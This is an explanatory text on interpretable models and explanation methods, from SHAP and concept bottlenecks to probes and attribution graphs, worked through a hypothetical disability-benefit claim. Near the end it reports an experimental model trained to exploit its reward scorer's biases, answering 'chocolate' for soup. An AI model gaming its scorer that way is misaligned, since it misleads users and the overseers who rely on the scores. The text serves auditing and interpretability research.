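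Opaque models do have an advantage on some tabular data. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared models on 51 datasets and found that combining many differently tuned versions of a model gave the best results. Deep networks combined this way equalled or beat collections of decision trees, and networks pretrained on other tables led on small datasets. The comparison leaves out data that change over time. Benefit rules and claimants do change, so an advantage measured this way may not last in a benefits office.

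Some researchers try to keep the pretrained network and make its last step readable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) makes every prediction a weighted average of the outcomes of old cases, with weights that anyone can inspect. In its developers' own test on 55 datasets, accuracy was 82.88 per cent, within 0.2 per cent of the opaque version. The office could then list the old claims that counted most towards a refusal, but a network would still determine which old claims resembled the new one.

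On this evidence, an office with a table of case data should assume that a readable model is good enough until its own tests show otherwise. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a simple model, moving to an additive one, and measuring the gain from each increase in complexity. The office should also test whether its staff can understand the printed model. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025), a review, describes a study in real policy settings that found no direct trade-off between readability and accuracy, but also found that readable models were not inherently easier to explain.

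### Accuracy on images and free text

Medical evidence often arrives as a scan or a doctor's letter. An additive model with a curve for every pixel would be useless to a reader, because a single pixel has no medical meaning. Rudin concedes that deep learning has major performance advantages in image recognition and that readability is much harder to define there. The comparisons on tabular data don't show which kind of model to choose for letters either, since someone first has to turn the letter into a table.

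For this kind of material, her third premise depends on partly readable networks. The most important designs are the concept bottleneck and the prototype network.

### How a concept bottleneck works

A concept bottleneck is a network with two parts, as Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*. The encoder takes the raw material, such as a medical report, and predicts a value for each named concept. The head computes the output from these values alone.

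Training requires old files in which people have labelled the concepts. For the benefits office, doctors might have to mark in thousands of reports whether the claimant could sit through a working day. Engineers can train the two parts separately, train the head on the finished encoder's predictions, or train both together. In joint training, a program minimises this quantity:

λ × (error on the concepts) + (error on the final output)

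The engineers choose λ, the weight of the training penalty for wrong concept values. If they set it to zero, the result is an ordinary network.

Suppose the benefits office uses three concepts and a head that adds their contributions to a constant of −1.1. For the claimant, the sum is again 1.4 and the refusal score is 0.80.

| Concept | Value | Contribution | Score with the opposite value |
|---|---|---|---|
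| Can sit through a working day | yes | +1.7 | 0.43 (grant) |
| Can use both hands | yes | +0.8 | 0.65 (refuse) |
| Needs unscheduled rest | no | 0 (yes would subtract 2.0) | 0.35 (grant) |

The office could now write to her that it refused the claim because it found she can sit through a working day and doesn't need unscheduled rest, and that it would have granted the claim if either finding had been different. She can dispute these findings. If her doctor confirms that she can't sit for more than twenty minutes, an official can correct the value and recalculate the score.

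The office still can't tell her how the network derived from her medical report that she can sit all day. The encoder is a deep network, and it may have learned to give that result whenever a report is short, which would put patients of the northern clinic at a disadvantage. The office could check this by comparing the concept values with doctors' examinations, separately for each clinic. This is easier than checking a refusal score, because a doctor can examine whether someone is able to sit.

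### Leakage and how to measure it

The letter is accurate only if each concept value carries no information beyond what its name describes. Suppose the values are numbers between 0 and 1 instead of yes or no. The network might assign 0.99 to northern claimants who can sit and 0.90 to all other claimants who can sit. Both numbers count as yes, so a check of the concept would find no error. But with a large enough weight, the head could use the difference to refuse northern claimants. Researchers call this leakage. Training encourages it because the extra information reduces the error on the final output.

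Parisini and colleagues give the example of a network that recommends cancer treatment based on concepts from a tissue sample, such as how aggressive the tumour appears. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. Because none of the concepts covers this, the network may learn to encode it in the value for aggressiveness. A doctor who corrects that value then unknowingly changes the hidden information too.

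A direct way to test whether the head uses only the named concepts is to replace their predicted values with the true ones. If it does, its accuracy should not fall. Parisini and colleagues tried this on two networks trained on a small table of artificial data. Ordinary accuracy figures did not distinguish the two, since both predicted the concepts with more than 99 per cent accuracy and the outcome with about 99 per cent. With the true concept values, one did as well as a head trained on those values from the start, while the other fell 30 percentage points short.

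They also propose a score for each concept:

Concept-task leakage = I(ĉ, y) / H(y) − I(c, y) / H(y)

Here y is the outcome, c the true value of the concept and ĉ the network's value for it. H(y) is the uncertainty about the outcome, and I is how much knowing the concept value reduces that uncertainty. Negative results count as zero. If the true answer to "can she sit through a working day?" removes 20 per cent of the uncertainty and the network's value removes 35 per cent, the leakage score is 0.15. A second score measures whether concept values carry too much information about each other.

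Across eight datasets, the correlation between concept-task leakage and the loss of accuracy in the replacement test ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. It was lowest on real images of skin lesions, so an office should run the replacement test as well as measure leakage. A low leakage score can also mean that the model does not use its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) found almost no leakage in one design, 0.0017 against 0.0523 for an ordinary concept bottleneck, because that design predicted the outcome directly from the image. The office therefore has to check that changing a concept value changes the output.

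*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes another test, which starts with the concepts least related to the outcome. If the true answer to "can she use both hands?" hardly predicts who gets the benefit, but the network's value for that concept predicts it well, the value must contain other information.

The surest remedy is to train the two parts separately and pass the head only a yes or no for each concept, a design that leaves no room for leakage. The network then can't compensate for a concept missing from the list, so accuracy may fall. This may even help a public authority, since a fall suggests that the list is incomplete and officials can add the missing concept openly. More elaborate designs represent each concept by many numbers and often match the accuracy of ordinary networks, but Parisini and colleagues found that much of this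 accuracy comes from leaked information.

### How a prototype network works

A prototype network compares parts of a new image with parts of its training images. Rudin's example is a network that identifies birds. It learns typical parts for each species, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow. Given a new photograph, it measures how closely each region resembles the learned parts. It then adds up the weighted similarities to find the most likely species, so the similarities are the actual basis of the output. Rudin reports that such networks have been about as accurate as the opaque networks they came from.

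A benefits office could use this design on scans of the spine and show the claimant which region resembled which earlier scan. She would still not know how they were alike, for example in the bone or in the brightness of the image, because the layers that measure the resemblance are opaque. Rudin criticises heat maps for showing where a network looks but not what it does with that part of the image, and this criticism still partly applies to prototype networks. The office would also have to consider whether it may show one claimant another person's scan.

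### When each choice is defensible

For a table like the one in the disability case, the office should normally use a readable model. The best argument against this is that mistakes hurt people. If a network decided two more cases in every hundred correctly, an office with 100,000 claims a year would make 2,000 fewer mistakes. A disabled person who got her benefit as a result might reasonably care more about that than about a readable formula.

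A network's advantage over a readable model justifies choosing it only if that advantage is real. The office's old files record what officials decided, so a network that matches them more closely may only be better at repeating their mistakes. Readable models can also do better in practice than tests on a fixed set of data suggest. In Rudin's work on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the methods differed by at most 1 per cent on the same data, but reading the models helped her team find and correct errors in the data, which improved the predictions significantly.

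A readable model needs testing too. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes an additive model with 15 inputs that selected welfare applications for investigation. In the first test, it wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship more often than Dutch citizens. The city adjusted the weight of cases in the training data, and the bias largely disappeared. In a live pilot in 2023, the model instead wrongly flagged Dutch citizens more often, and the city shelved the pilot. Investigators found both problems by comparing outcomes between groups, which they could also have done with an opaque model.

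The office has good reason to use a network for scans and letters, but it can limit the network to extracting concepts that a doctor or official confirms, and use a readable model to make the decision from them. A fully opaque network is easier to defend where it clearly outperforms these alternatives on independently checked outcomes and its errors do little harm. Using one to select claims for quick approval might be defensible if an official reviews each approval and the other claims get the usual examination. Using one to refuse claims automatically would require much stronger evidence. In France, the office would also have to be able to explain a fully automated decision, however accurate the network was.

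## Measuring which inputs and concepts change the output

The basic way to find a deep network's decision criteria is to change something about a case, run the network again and compare the outputs. The methods in this section differ in what they change and in how they summarise the results.

Suppose the office now has a full-size network, too large to read as the miniature one was, that gives the same disability claim the same refusal score of 0.80. An auditor substitutes a reference value for an input rather than deleting it, because the network needs a number for each input. Here the reference values are the medical findings and work history of a typical past claimant, and a postcode outside the north. Three inputs give eight combinations of actual and reference values.

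| Inputs at the claimant's actual values | Refusal score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.30 |
| Findings | 0.50 |
| History | 0.40 |
| Postcode | 0.40 |
| Findings and history | 0.60 |
| Findings and postcode | 0.70 |
| History and postcode | 0.45 |
| All three | 0.80 |

If the auditor only wants to know whether the network relies on postcode, she can replace that input and compare the scores, which here fall from 0.80 to 0.60. She should start with this test whenever she suspects that a particular property affects the score, because anyone with access to the network can repeat it.

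The test is less useful for dividing responsibility among the inputs. Replacing only the findings lowers the score by 0.35, only the history by 0.10, and only the postcode by 0.20. These effects add up to 0.65, but the claimant's score is only 0.50 above the reference score. The sum is larger because the inputs interact. Findings alone raise the reference score by 0.20 and postcode alone by 0.10, but together they raise it by 0.40.

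### Shapley values

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. Lundberg and Lee adapted it to machine learning in 2017 under the name SHAP, which is still among the most widely used methods of attribution, meaning methods that give each input a number for its share in one output. The idea is to switch the inputs from reference to actual values one at a time, in every possible order, and average the effect of each input:

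φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the share of input i, and n is the number of inputs. S is a group of other inputs that already have their actual values, |S| is the size of that group, and v(S) is the resulting score. The sum runs over every possible group S, including the empty one. With three inputs, the first bracket is 1/3 if S contains none or both of the others, and 1/6 if it contains one. For postcode, the terms are:

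- S is empty: 1/3 × (0.40 − 0.30) = 0.033
- S contains findings: 1/6 × (0.70 − 0.50) = 0.033
- S contains history: 1/6 × (0.45 − 0.40) = 0.008
- S contains both: 1/3 × (0.80 − 0.60) = 0.067

Postcode's share is 0.142. The same calculation gives 0.267 for findings and 0.092 for history. The three shares add up to the full difference of 0.50, allowing for rounding.

An auditor would choose Shapley values to get an overview of many inputs, or to see which ones tend to have large shares across thousands of claims. An input's share in a single claim can differ from how much the score would change if that input changed. Living in the north has a share of 0.142 in this claimant's score, but if she moved away, her score would fall by 0.20 to 0.60, and the office would still refuse her claim.

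### How reference values change the shares

If the auditor keeps the same reference values for findings and history but changes the reference postcode to a northern one, the claimant's postcode equals the reference, so switching it never changes the score. The reference score is then 0.40, and the shares become 0.325 for findings, 0.075 for history and zero for postcode.

Both calculations use the same network and claim, but the first compares the claimant with a typical claimant from elsewhere, and the second with a typical claimant from the north. If she complains that the office treats northerners worse, the second calculation hides what she is complaining about. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) shows the same effect with an artificial dataset of two population groups. Changing the reference data from everyone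 to one group moved almost all of the attribution from one input to the other. An authority could exploit this choice of reference data when it explains a refusal.

### How correlated inputs change the shares

The auditor can also replace inputs with values from real files instead of a single typical value, but she must then decide which files to use. Of the two networks introduced at the beginning, network A relies only on findings and network B only on postcode. In the office's files, weak findings always come with a northern postcode. Suppose half the files are of this kind, and each network scores them 0.80 and all others 0.20, so the average score is 0.50. The auditor wants to explain a score of 0.80 for a northern claimant with weak findings.

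In the marginal approach, she fills in missing inputs from files picked at random. In the conditional approach, she uses only files that match the inputs she has already fixed. If she has fixed a northern postcode, for example, every matching file contains weak findings.

| Network and approach | Share of findings | Share of postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Network A, marginal | 0.30 | 0 |
| Network B, marginal | 0 | 0.30 |
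| Network A, conditional | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Network B, conditional | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The conditional approach gives half the credit to an input that the network ignores, and it can't distinguish the two networks. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two approaches agree in general only if the inputs are independent.

To find a decision criterion, the auditor should therefore use the marginal approach. Its weakness is that the network has to score combinations of inputs that do not occur in the files, such as strong findings from the north. Training did not determine how the network behaves on such cases, so the result may depend on claims that no one will ever make. The conditional approach avoids such combinations and is better for finding out what information an input carries about the others.

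### Results that change from run to run

Calculating exact Shapley values takes eight runs of the network for three inputs but more than a billion for thirty, so software estimates them from a random sample of input combinations. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, also relies on sampling. It makes many slightly altered copies of a case, runs them through the network and fits a weighted sum to the outputs. The weights in that sum are the attributions.

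Random sampling can change which inputs SHAP ranks as most important. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, give the example of a loan application that a network rejected with high confidence. The first SHAP run ranked the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest. A second run on the same network and application ranked savings, the checking account and credit history highest. The researchers found substantial instability across several datasets and model types, using 100 reference records per run, a number common in SHAP's own tutorials. They also cite earlier work in which stability improved as the number of records rose to 1,000.

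An office that uses these methods should repeat the calculation and report how much the shares vary. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) uses such repetitions to measure how much SHAP and LIME results vary when nothing has changed. A difference between two attributions that is smaller than this variation may be noise.

### Saliency maps for images

A scan has thousands of pixels, so auditors usually display their influence as a saliency map, an image in which brighter areas mattered more to the output. The earliest version for deep networks, from 2013, uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when a pixel changes very slightly. Researchers have since added methods that cover larger changes or whole regions:

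- **Occlusion** covers or blurs one patch of the image at a time and records how far the output falls.
- **Integrated Gradients** starts from a reference image, usually black, and moves in small steps to the actual scan. It averages each pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the pixel's difference from the reference. A pixel that is black in the scan therefore gets a share of zero, even if the network depends on its being dark.
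- **Grad-CAM** takes the activations of a late layer that still preserves the layout of the image and weights them by their effect on the output. The map is coarse because such a layer divides the image into fairly large cells.

These methods are several years old but still in use. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), a November audit of mammography networks, uses all three, with an occlusion window 12.5 millimetres wide. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026), from the same month, uses Grad-CAM and two related methods, as well as Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP.

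Rudin objects that even if a bright region shows where the network "looked", as people often assume, it doesn't show what the network did with that region. Suppose a benefits office runs a network on spine scans and the map highlights one vertebra. The network may have responded to a fracture, a metal screw from an old operation, or a shade of grey typical of one clinic's scanner. All three could produce the same bright patch, and a doctor who sees a fracture there will probably assume the network detected it.

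A map may not be specific to the output it is meant to explain. *CASE* (2025) compares the map for a network's most likely answer with the map for its second choice. On VGG, an older image network, the two maps overlapped by more than half for most methods. Grad-CAM also doesn't show whether a region counted for or against the result, according to a review for pathologists, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026).

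An office also cannot rely on a method's good results with another type of network. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested 13 methods on eight image networks in *Does Explainability Transfer?*. The methods' rankings on convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, did not reliably carry over to transformers, which divide the image into patches and relate the patches to each other. Grad-CAM and a close variant seemed to locate objects very well on most networks when their maps were checked against rectangles drawn around the objects. A stricter check against the objects' outlines showed that much of this success was due to the lenient test.

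Saliency maps are most useful when the location they highlight is suspicious in itself. If the bright spot is on a metal token in the corner of an X-ray, as it might have been for the pneumonia network, the auditor can remove the token from the image and run the network again to see whether the output changes.

### Counterfactual cases

A counterfactual case is the nearest case for which the network gives a different outcome. In 2017 Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed giving such cases to people affected by automated decisions, so that they could understand, contest or change the outcome. For the benefits office, a program would search for a set of inputs x′ that minimises

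distance(x, x′), subject to a refusal score of 0.50 or less for x′

where x is the actual claim. The table of eight scores already contains some candidates. With the reference findings, the claimant would score 0.45, so the office would grant the claim. It would also do so if she had the reference work history and lived outside the north, because her score would then be exactly 0.50. The first counterfactual concerns only her health, and the second doesn't mention it. Which is nearer depends on how the program weighs a change in medical findings against a change of address, and mathematics can't settle that.

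Larger sets of inputs leave even more counterfactuals to choose from. On a standard credit dataset with 20 inputs, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person. For a typical person, fewer than half of the counterfactuals they generated for one model also worked for another model.

An auditor would use a counterfactual to find out what would have changed the outcome. French courts ask a similar question when one of several grounds for a decision is unlawful. Here the office would have refused the claim even with the reference postcode, which gives a score of 0.60. But a counterfactual shows only one set of changes that would move the score across the threshold. Inputs it leaves unchanged may still have affected the score, as postcode does here.

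With images, the program has to produce an altered picture, and many methods use a second network to generate it. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) object in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* that this explains one opaque model with another. A darker patch in the new scan, for example, may be a product of the generator and not reflect the classifier's criterion. Their method uses no generator, and instead shifts a small region of the healthy-looking scan towards pixel values that were decisive in a similar scan classified as diseased, until the classification changes. The result need not look like a real disease. If a medically meaningless change is enough to produce a diagnosis, the auditor has found a defect in the network.

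### Concept activation vectors

Been Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors in 2018 to test whether a concept people can name, such as "irregular pigment", affects a network's output. The method requires access to the network's internal activations.

Suppose the office suspects that its network recognises the northern clinic's letterhead on medical reports. The auditor collects reports with the letterhead and reports without it, runs them all through the network and records the activations in one layer. She then trains a simple classifier to separate the two groups. The concept activation vector, v, is the direction in which activations move most directly from the group without the letterhead towards the group with it. For a report x, the network's sensitivity to the concept is

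S(x) = ∇g(h(x)) · v

where h(x) is the list of activations in that layer, and g is the rest of the network, which turns them into an output. The gradient ∇g lists how quickly the output rises with each activation. To get S(x), the auditor multiplies each of these rates by the matching number in v and adds up the products. In a layer with two units, where the gradient is (1, −2) and the vector is (0.8, −0.6), the sensitivity is 0.8 + 1.2 = 2.0. It is positive, so a slight move towards "letterhead" raises the refusal score.

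The auditor repeats this for all refused claims and calculates the proportion with a positive sensitivity, which is 0.90 if 90 out of 100 are positive. She also has to build vectors from randomly chosen groups of reports, because a meaningless direction can produce a high proportion.

This method suits an auditor who already has a list of professional or forbidden concepts and examples of each. It can't find a concept that nobody has listed. The proportion measures only how often the concept raises the score, so many tiny effects can give 0.90. The vector may also represent something other than its label. The northern clinic writes short reports, so the classifier may have separated short reports from long ones. The auditor can reduce this risk by matching the two groups for length, or by putting the northern clinic's letterhead on other clinics' reports and checking whether the scores change.

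### How often methods disagree about the same case

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compares six attribution methods, including LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, on tables, news texts and photographs. For a network trained on data about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite order for several defendants. On the news texts, most pairs gave fewer than a tenth of the most important words the same rank. On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and SHAP when both worked with larger image regions, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and another gradient method, which worked with single pixels.

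*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, a 2026 study of credit risk, found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important inputs, but the input LIME ranked first was eleventh in SHAP's ranking. These rankings cover the whole model, so they don't show how often the two methods would differ about a single applicant.

In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) trace the disagreements between comparable methods to how those methods treat interactions and correlated inputs. The disability claim shows the effect of interactions. Postcode adds 0.10 to the score when all other inputs have their reference values, and 0.20 when they have their actual values. The Shapley share of 0.142 is a weighted average over these and the cases in between. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. Herbinger and colleagues suggest dividing the cases into groups within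 which interactions or correlations are weak, so that the methods agree more closely. An office might, for instance, analyse claims with weak and strong findings separately.

Two methods may produce the same attribution because they share an unsuitable reference value, so their agreement isn't enough reason to accept it. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) notes that agreement doesn't establish that either method is faithful to the model.

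Bordt and colleagues go further and argue that a complicated model generally has no unique true reason for a decision. They are probably right that there is no single correct way to divide 0.80 among three interacting inputs. But there is a correct answer to whether this claim would have scored above 0.50 with the reference postcode, and it is yes.

### What the impossibility results prove

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a limit for methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the shares it assigns to the inputs add up to the difference between the actual output and the average reference output. It is linear if, in an additive model, an input's share depends only on that input's curve.

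The theorem concerns a person who sees only the attribution and wants to infer how the output responds to changes near the actual case. Her sensitivity is the rate at which she detects a particular response when it is present, and her specificity is the rate at which she rules it out when it is absent. In the worst case, the two rates add up to at most 1, which she could also achieve by tossing a coin.

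An attribution measured against a reference value does not show how the output changes between that value and the actual input. Suppose a model's only input is a medical score that rises with the evidence of limitation. The claimant's score of 0.4 gives a refusal score of 0.80, and the reference value of 0.7 gives 0.30, so the attribution to medical findings is 0.50. Between these two points, the refusal score might fall steadily in one network, but first rise to 0.90 and then fall in another. Slightly stronger evidence would help the claimant with the first network and hurt her with the second, although the attribution is the same.

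The proof assumes that the input can take a range of values, so it doesn't directly cover a yes-or-no input such as whether someone lives in a given postcode. It also assumes that some reference values lie outside the region around the actual case, and that the model is flexible enough to behave one way in that region and quite differently elsewhere, as reasonably large networks are. The theorem doesn't prove that any particular SHAP value is misleading, and for a plain weighted sum the attributions are reliable.

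Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten ordinary networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They then used attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simple gradients and LIME sometimes did much better than guessing on tabular data, but no method did on images. The image experiments tested only individual pixels, so they don't show how well attributions work for larger regions.

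Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, argue that a ranking of strongly correlated inputs cannot at once reflect the model, stay the same after retraining and put every input in order. When they retrained collections of decision trees with new random seeds, the rankings were unstable on 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. The proof assumes that equally good models rely on the correlated inputs to different degrees. The conclusion follows almost immediately, because a ranking that reflects the model has to change when retraining produces a model that relies on those inputs differently. The result therefore gives no reason to distrust an analysis of the version in use. Caraker and colleagues also wrongly describe the earlier theorem as proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist, since SHAP has both.

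Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the network on enough altered cases to answer it. For a network with ten inputs whose output can't change faster than its inputs, they calculate that an auditor would need about 20,000 runs to have a probability of over 90 per cent of detecting whether changing the inputs by 5 per cent can move the output by more than 1 per cent, with no false alarms. That is practical for a table of case data, but the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For a scan or a long medical report, an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible changes. Attributions and saliency maps can help her decide which ones to try.

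## Inspecting the network's internal computations

Suppose the benefits office switches to a network that reads whole medical reports. An auditor can test only a fraction of the possible changes to such a report. If she has white-box access, meaning permission to examine the network's weights and internal activity as well as its outputs, she can also study the intermediate computations that lead to the score. She might then learn which properties of the report the network represents and which of them affect the result.

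The main benefit would be for claims she has not tested. Suppose she finds the internal activity through which a northern postcode raises the refusal score. She can then run thousands of claims from which the office has deleted the postcode and check whether the same activity appears. If it does, the network may be using something else in those files, perhaps the clinic's letterhead, as a substitute for the postcode.

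### Why one unit represents several things

Examining units one at a time to work out what each responds to usually fails, because most units respond to several unrelated things. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues described a unit in an image classifier that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. One likely cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units and so can't reserve a unit for each (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025).

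Two units are enough to show how this works. Suppose a network has to keep track of whether a report comes from the north, is handwritten or mentions surgery. It could use these activations:

- North: (1, 0)
- Handwritten: (0, 1)
- Surgery: (0.7, 0.7)

Both units now respond to surgery, and each also responds to another property. A handwritten report from the north would give (1, 1), which the network could wrongly classify as surgery. Such errors reduce its accuracy only slightly if the properties rarely occur together. Because each unit responds to more than one property, the auditor has to find a property by looking for a direction, which is a particular combination of activations across many units.

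### Linear probes

A linear probe is the kind of classifier that yields a concept activation vector, used here to find out whether a layer contains information about a property. From 2,000 old reports, half of them from the northern clinic, the auditor might take 1,500 and fit the weights w and the constant b in

probability of "north" = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

where h is the list of a report's activations in that layer. She then tests the probe on the other 500. If it identifies the clinic correctly 95 per cent of the time, when guessing would be right half the time, the layer contains information about the clinic.

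The probe does not show that the network uses this information. A network that reads reports has to process the letterhead, even if the letterhead doesn't affect its score. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) therefore recommends following a probe with an intervention. A failed probe isn't conclusive either, because the network may store the property in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

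### Activation patching

Activation patching tests whether the network uses the information. The auditor runs two versions of a case, copies part of the internal activity from one run into the other, and lets the network finish the calculation.

For the disability claim, the first run uses the claimant's actual postcode and gives 0.80. The second uses the reference postcode and gives 0.60. The rest of the file is the same, so the postcode accounts for the whole difference of 0.20. The auditor has used a probe to find a direction in one layer that separates northern claims from others, and she wants to know how much of the difference passes through it.

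Suppose the layer has two units. Their activations are (3, 1) in the first run and (1, 2) in the second, and the direction is (0.8, 0.6). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the products gives each run's value along the direction, 3.0 for the first and 2.0 for the second. She then moves the first run's activations back by the difference:

(3, 1) − 1.0 × (0.8, 0.6) = (2.2, 0.4)

The layer now has the second run's value along this direction and is otherwise unchanged. The remaining layers then run, and the network returns 0.65. This direction accounts for 0.15 of the 0.20 difference, or 75 per cent.

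The auditor can also copy in the opposite direction. The last row below supposes that this gives 0.70.

| Run | Postcode in the file | Value along the direction | Refusal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run | actual | its own | 0.80 |
| Second run | reference | its own | 0.60 |
| First run, patched | actual | from the second run | 0.65 |
| Second run, patched | reference | from the first run | 0.70 |

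In this second test, the direction accounts for only 0.10, or 50 per cent, of the difference. Both figures can be correct because the direction interacts with whatever else the postcode changes inside the network, just as the postcode and the findings interacted when the auditor changed the inputs.

The 75 per cent doesn't rule out other paths. Something else must carry the remaining 0.05. A second path may also become active only when the auditor alters the first, in which case 75 per cent understates the direction's normal role. The result also doesn't establish what the direction means. As with a concept activation vector, the label may be wrong, so the auditor would have to repeat the test on many pairs of claims.

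The percentage also depends on what she measures. If she measures the sums that the network converts into scores, the three values are 1.386, 0.405 and 0.619, and the direction's share is 78 per cent. The difference is small here, but Lan and colleagues warn that the choice of measure can change which components rank as most important. They add that patching may combine activations in ways the network normally would not, producing effects that don't occur in ordinary use.

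These choices can affect even experts' conclusions. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a network. A third study found that both were partly right but that their results were not comparable because their experiments differed.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and patching work best when the auditor already suspects a particular property. Sparse autoencoders are meant to reveal what a network represents without a list of suspects. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the activations of one layer as a combination of a few features, which it selects from a much longer list. In its simplest form, it computes

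f = max(0, E h + b) and ĥ = D f + c

where h is the layer's activations, f the strength of each feature and ĥ the reconstructed activations. A program adjusts E, D, b and c to minimise

(squared difference between h and ĥ) + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

The first term penalises lost information. The second discourages the autoencoder from using many features at once, and engineers choose λ to set the balance between them. In the two-unit example, a good autoencoder would represent (0.7, 0.7) as "surgery" alone, since combining "north" and "handwritten" would require a larger total activation.

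A person or a language model then reads the texts in which a feature is strongest and labels the feature. At the benefits office, the auditor could look for features with suspicious labels among those active in refused claims, then change them to see whether the score falls. But the label may be wrong. Lan and colleagues also note that a feature can fail to respond when its concept is present, so the clinic could have mattered even if the "northern clinic" feature was inactive.

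### Comparisons with simple probes

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tests whether sparse features improve on ordinary probes. It uses 113 sets of texts, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a newspaper had printed a headline on its front page. It compares ordinary probes, trained on the activations of Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model with about 9 billion weights, with probes trained on the 16 or 128 sparse features that differed most between the "yes" and "no" texts. If these features captured meaningful concepts, they should have helped most when examples were few, unbalanced or wrongly labelled.

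The researchers simulated a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps the one that works best on validation data. In ordinary conditions, this procedure selected sparse features for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including them among the options slightly lowered performance on average. Sparse features did not meaningfully improve performance when data were scarce or unbalanced. In direct comparisons, ordinary probes also did better with wrong labels and with altered test texts, such as texts in another language.

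*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) made a similar comparison on eight text datasets, and both methods scored 92.21. A third method, which computes the sparse features separately for each text, did better. This suggests that the problem may be how autoencoders find sparse features, rather than the idea of sparse features itself.

An auditor who wants to know whether the network represents a property she can name should therefore use a probe. A sparse autoencoder makes more sense when she doesn't know what to look for, although Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple methods could detect misleading correlations and faulty data about as well. The labels on the autoencoder's features still helped them diagnose some probes. One probe had to detect the phrase "living room", but one of its eight features had a label about scientific experiments. For this task and one other, keeping only the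 most relevant feature improved performance on altered texts by 0.024 and 0.052, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph traces a path through such features from the input to the output in a single case. Lindsey and colleagues produced graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024, in five steps:

1. They trained a substitute for the layers that process each word, built from 30 million features. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a layer's activations, whereas this substitute imitates what the layers do with their input.
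2. For one prompt, they added an error term wherever the substitute differed from the original. They also fixed the attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words, at their original values. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains, the corrected substitute behaves exactly like the original, but only on that prompt.
3. They calculated how much each feature contributed to later ones. With the rest fixed, this is the feature's activation multiplied by the strength of the connection.
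4. They removed the weak connections and grouped related features by hand.
5. They changed features in the original model to check whether its output changed as the graph predicted.

The last step is necessary because the graph describes the substitute, which may reach the same output in a different way.

In the simplest example, the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". The graph showed a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it used the intermediate step. But the graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model had not relied on that step alone.

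*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses a medical example from the same research. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe abdominal pain, a mild headache and nausea, and the model had to suggest another symptom to ask about. The graph showed features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt had not named. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model's leading suggestion changed to decreased appetite, which is a sign of the alternative diagnosis, a bile duct disorder. A benefits office would want this kind of result for its own network because it connects the output to a professional concept and tests that connection.

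A weak path in a graph can still determine the answer. Engineers trained one experimental model to suit the known biases of the program that scored its answers, including higher scores for recipes with chocolate. Asked for the best ingredient for soup, the model answered "chocolate". In the graph, features representing those biases contributed only weakly to the answer, but when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed them, the answer changed to "vegetables". An office that ignored every weak path could therefore overlook a criterion that changes the outcome.

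### How much attribution graphs explain

Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is their own rough estimate, and "satisfying" has no fixed definition. Even in the successful cases, they believe they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They chose their published examples because the method worked on them, so the examples show that certain mechanisms exist but not how common they are.

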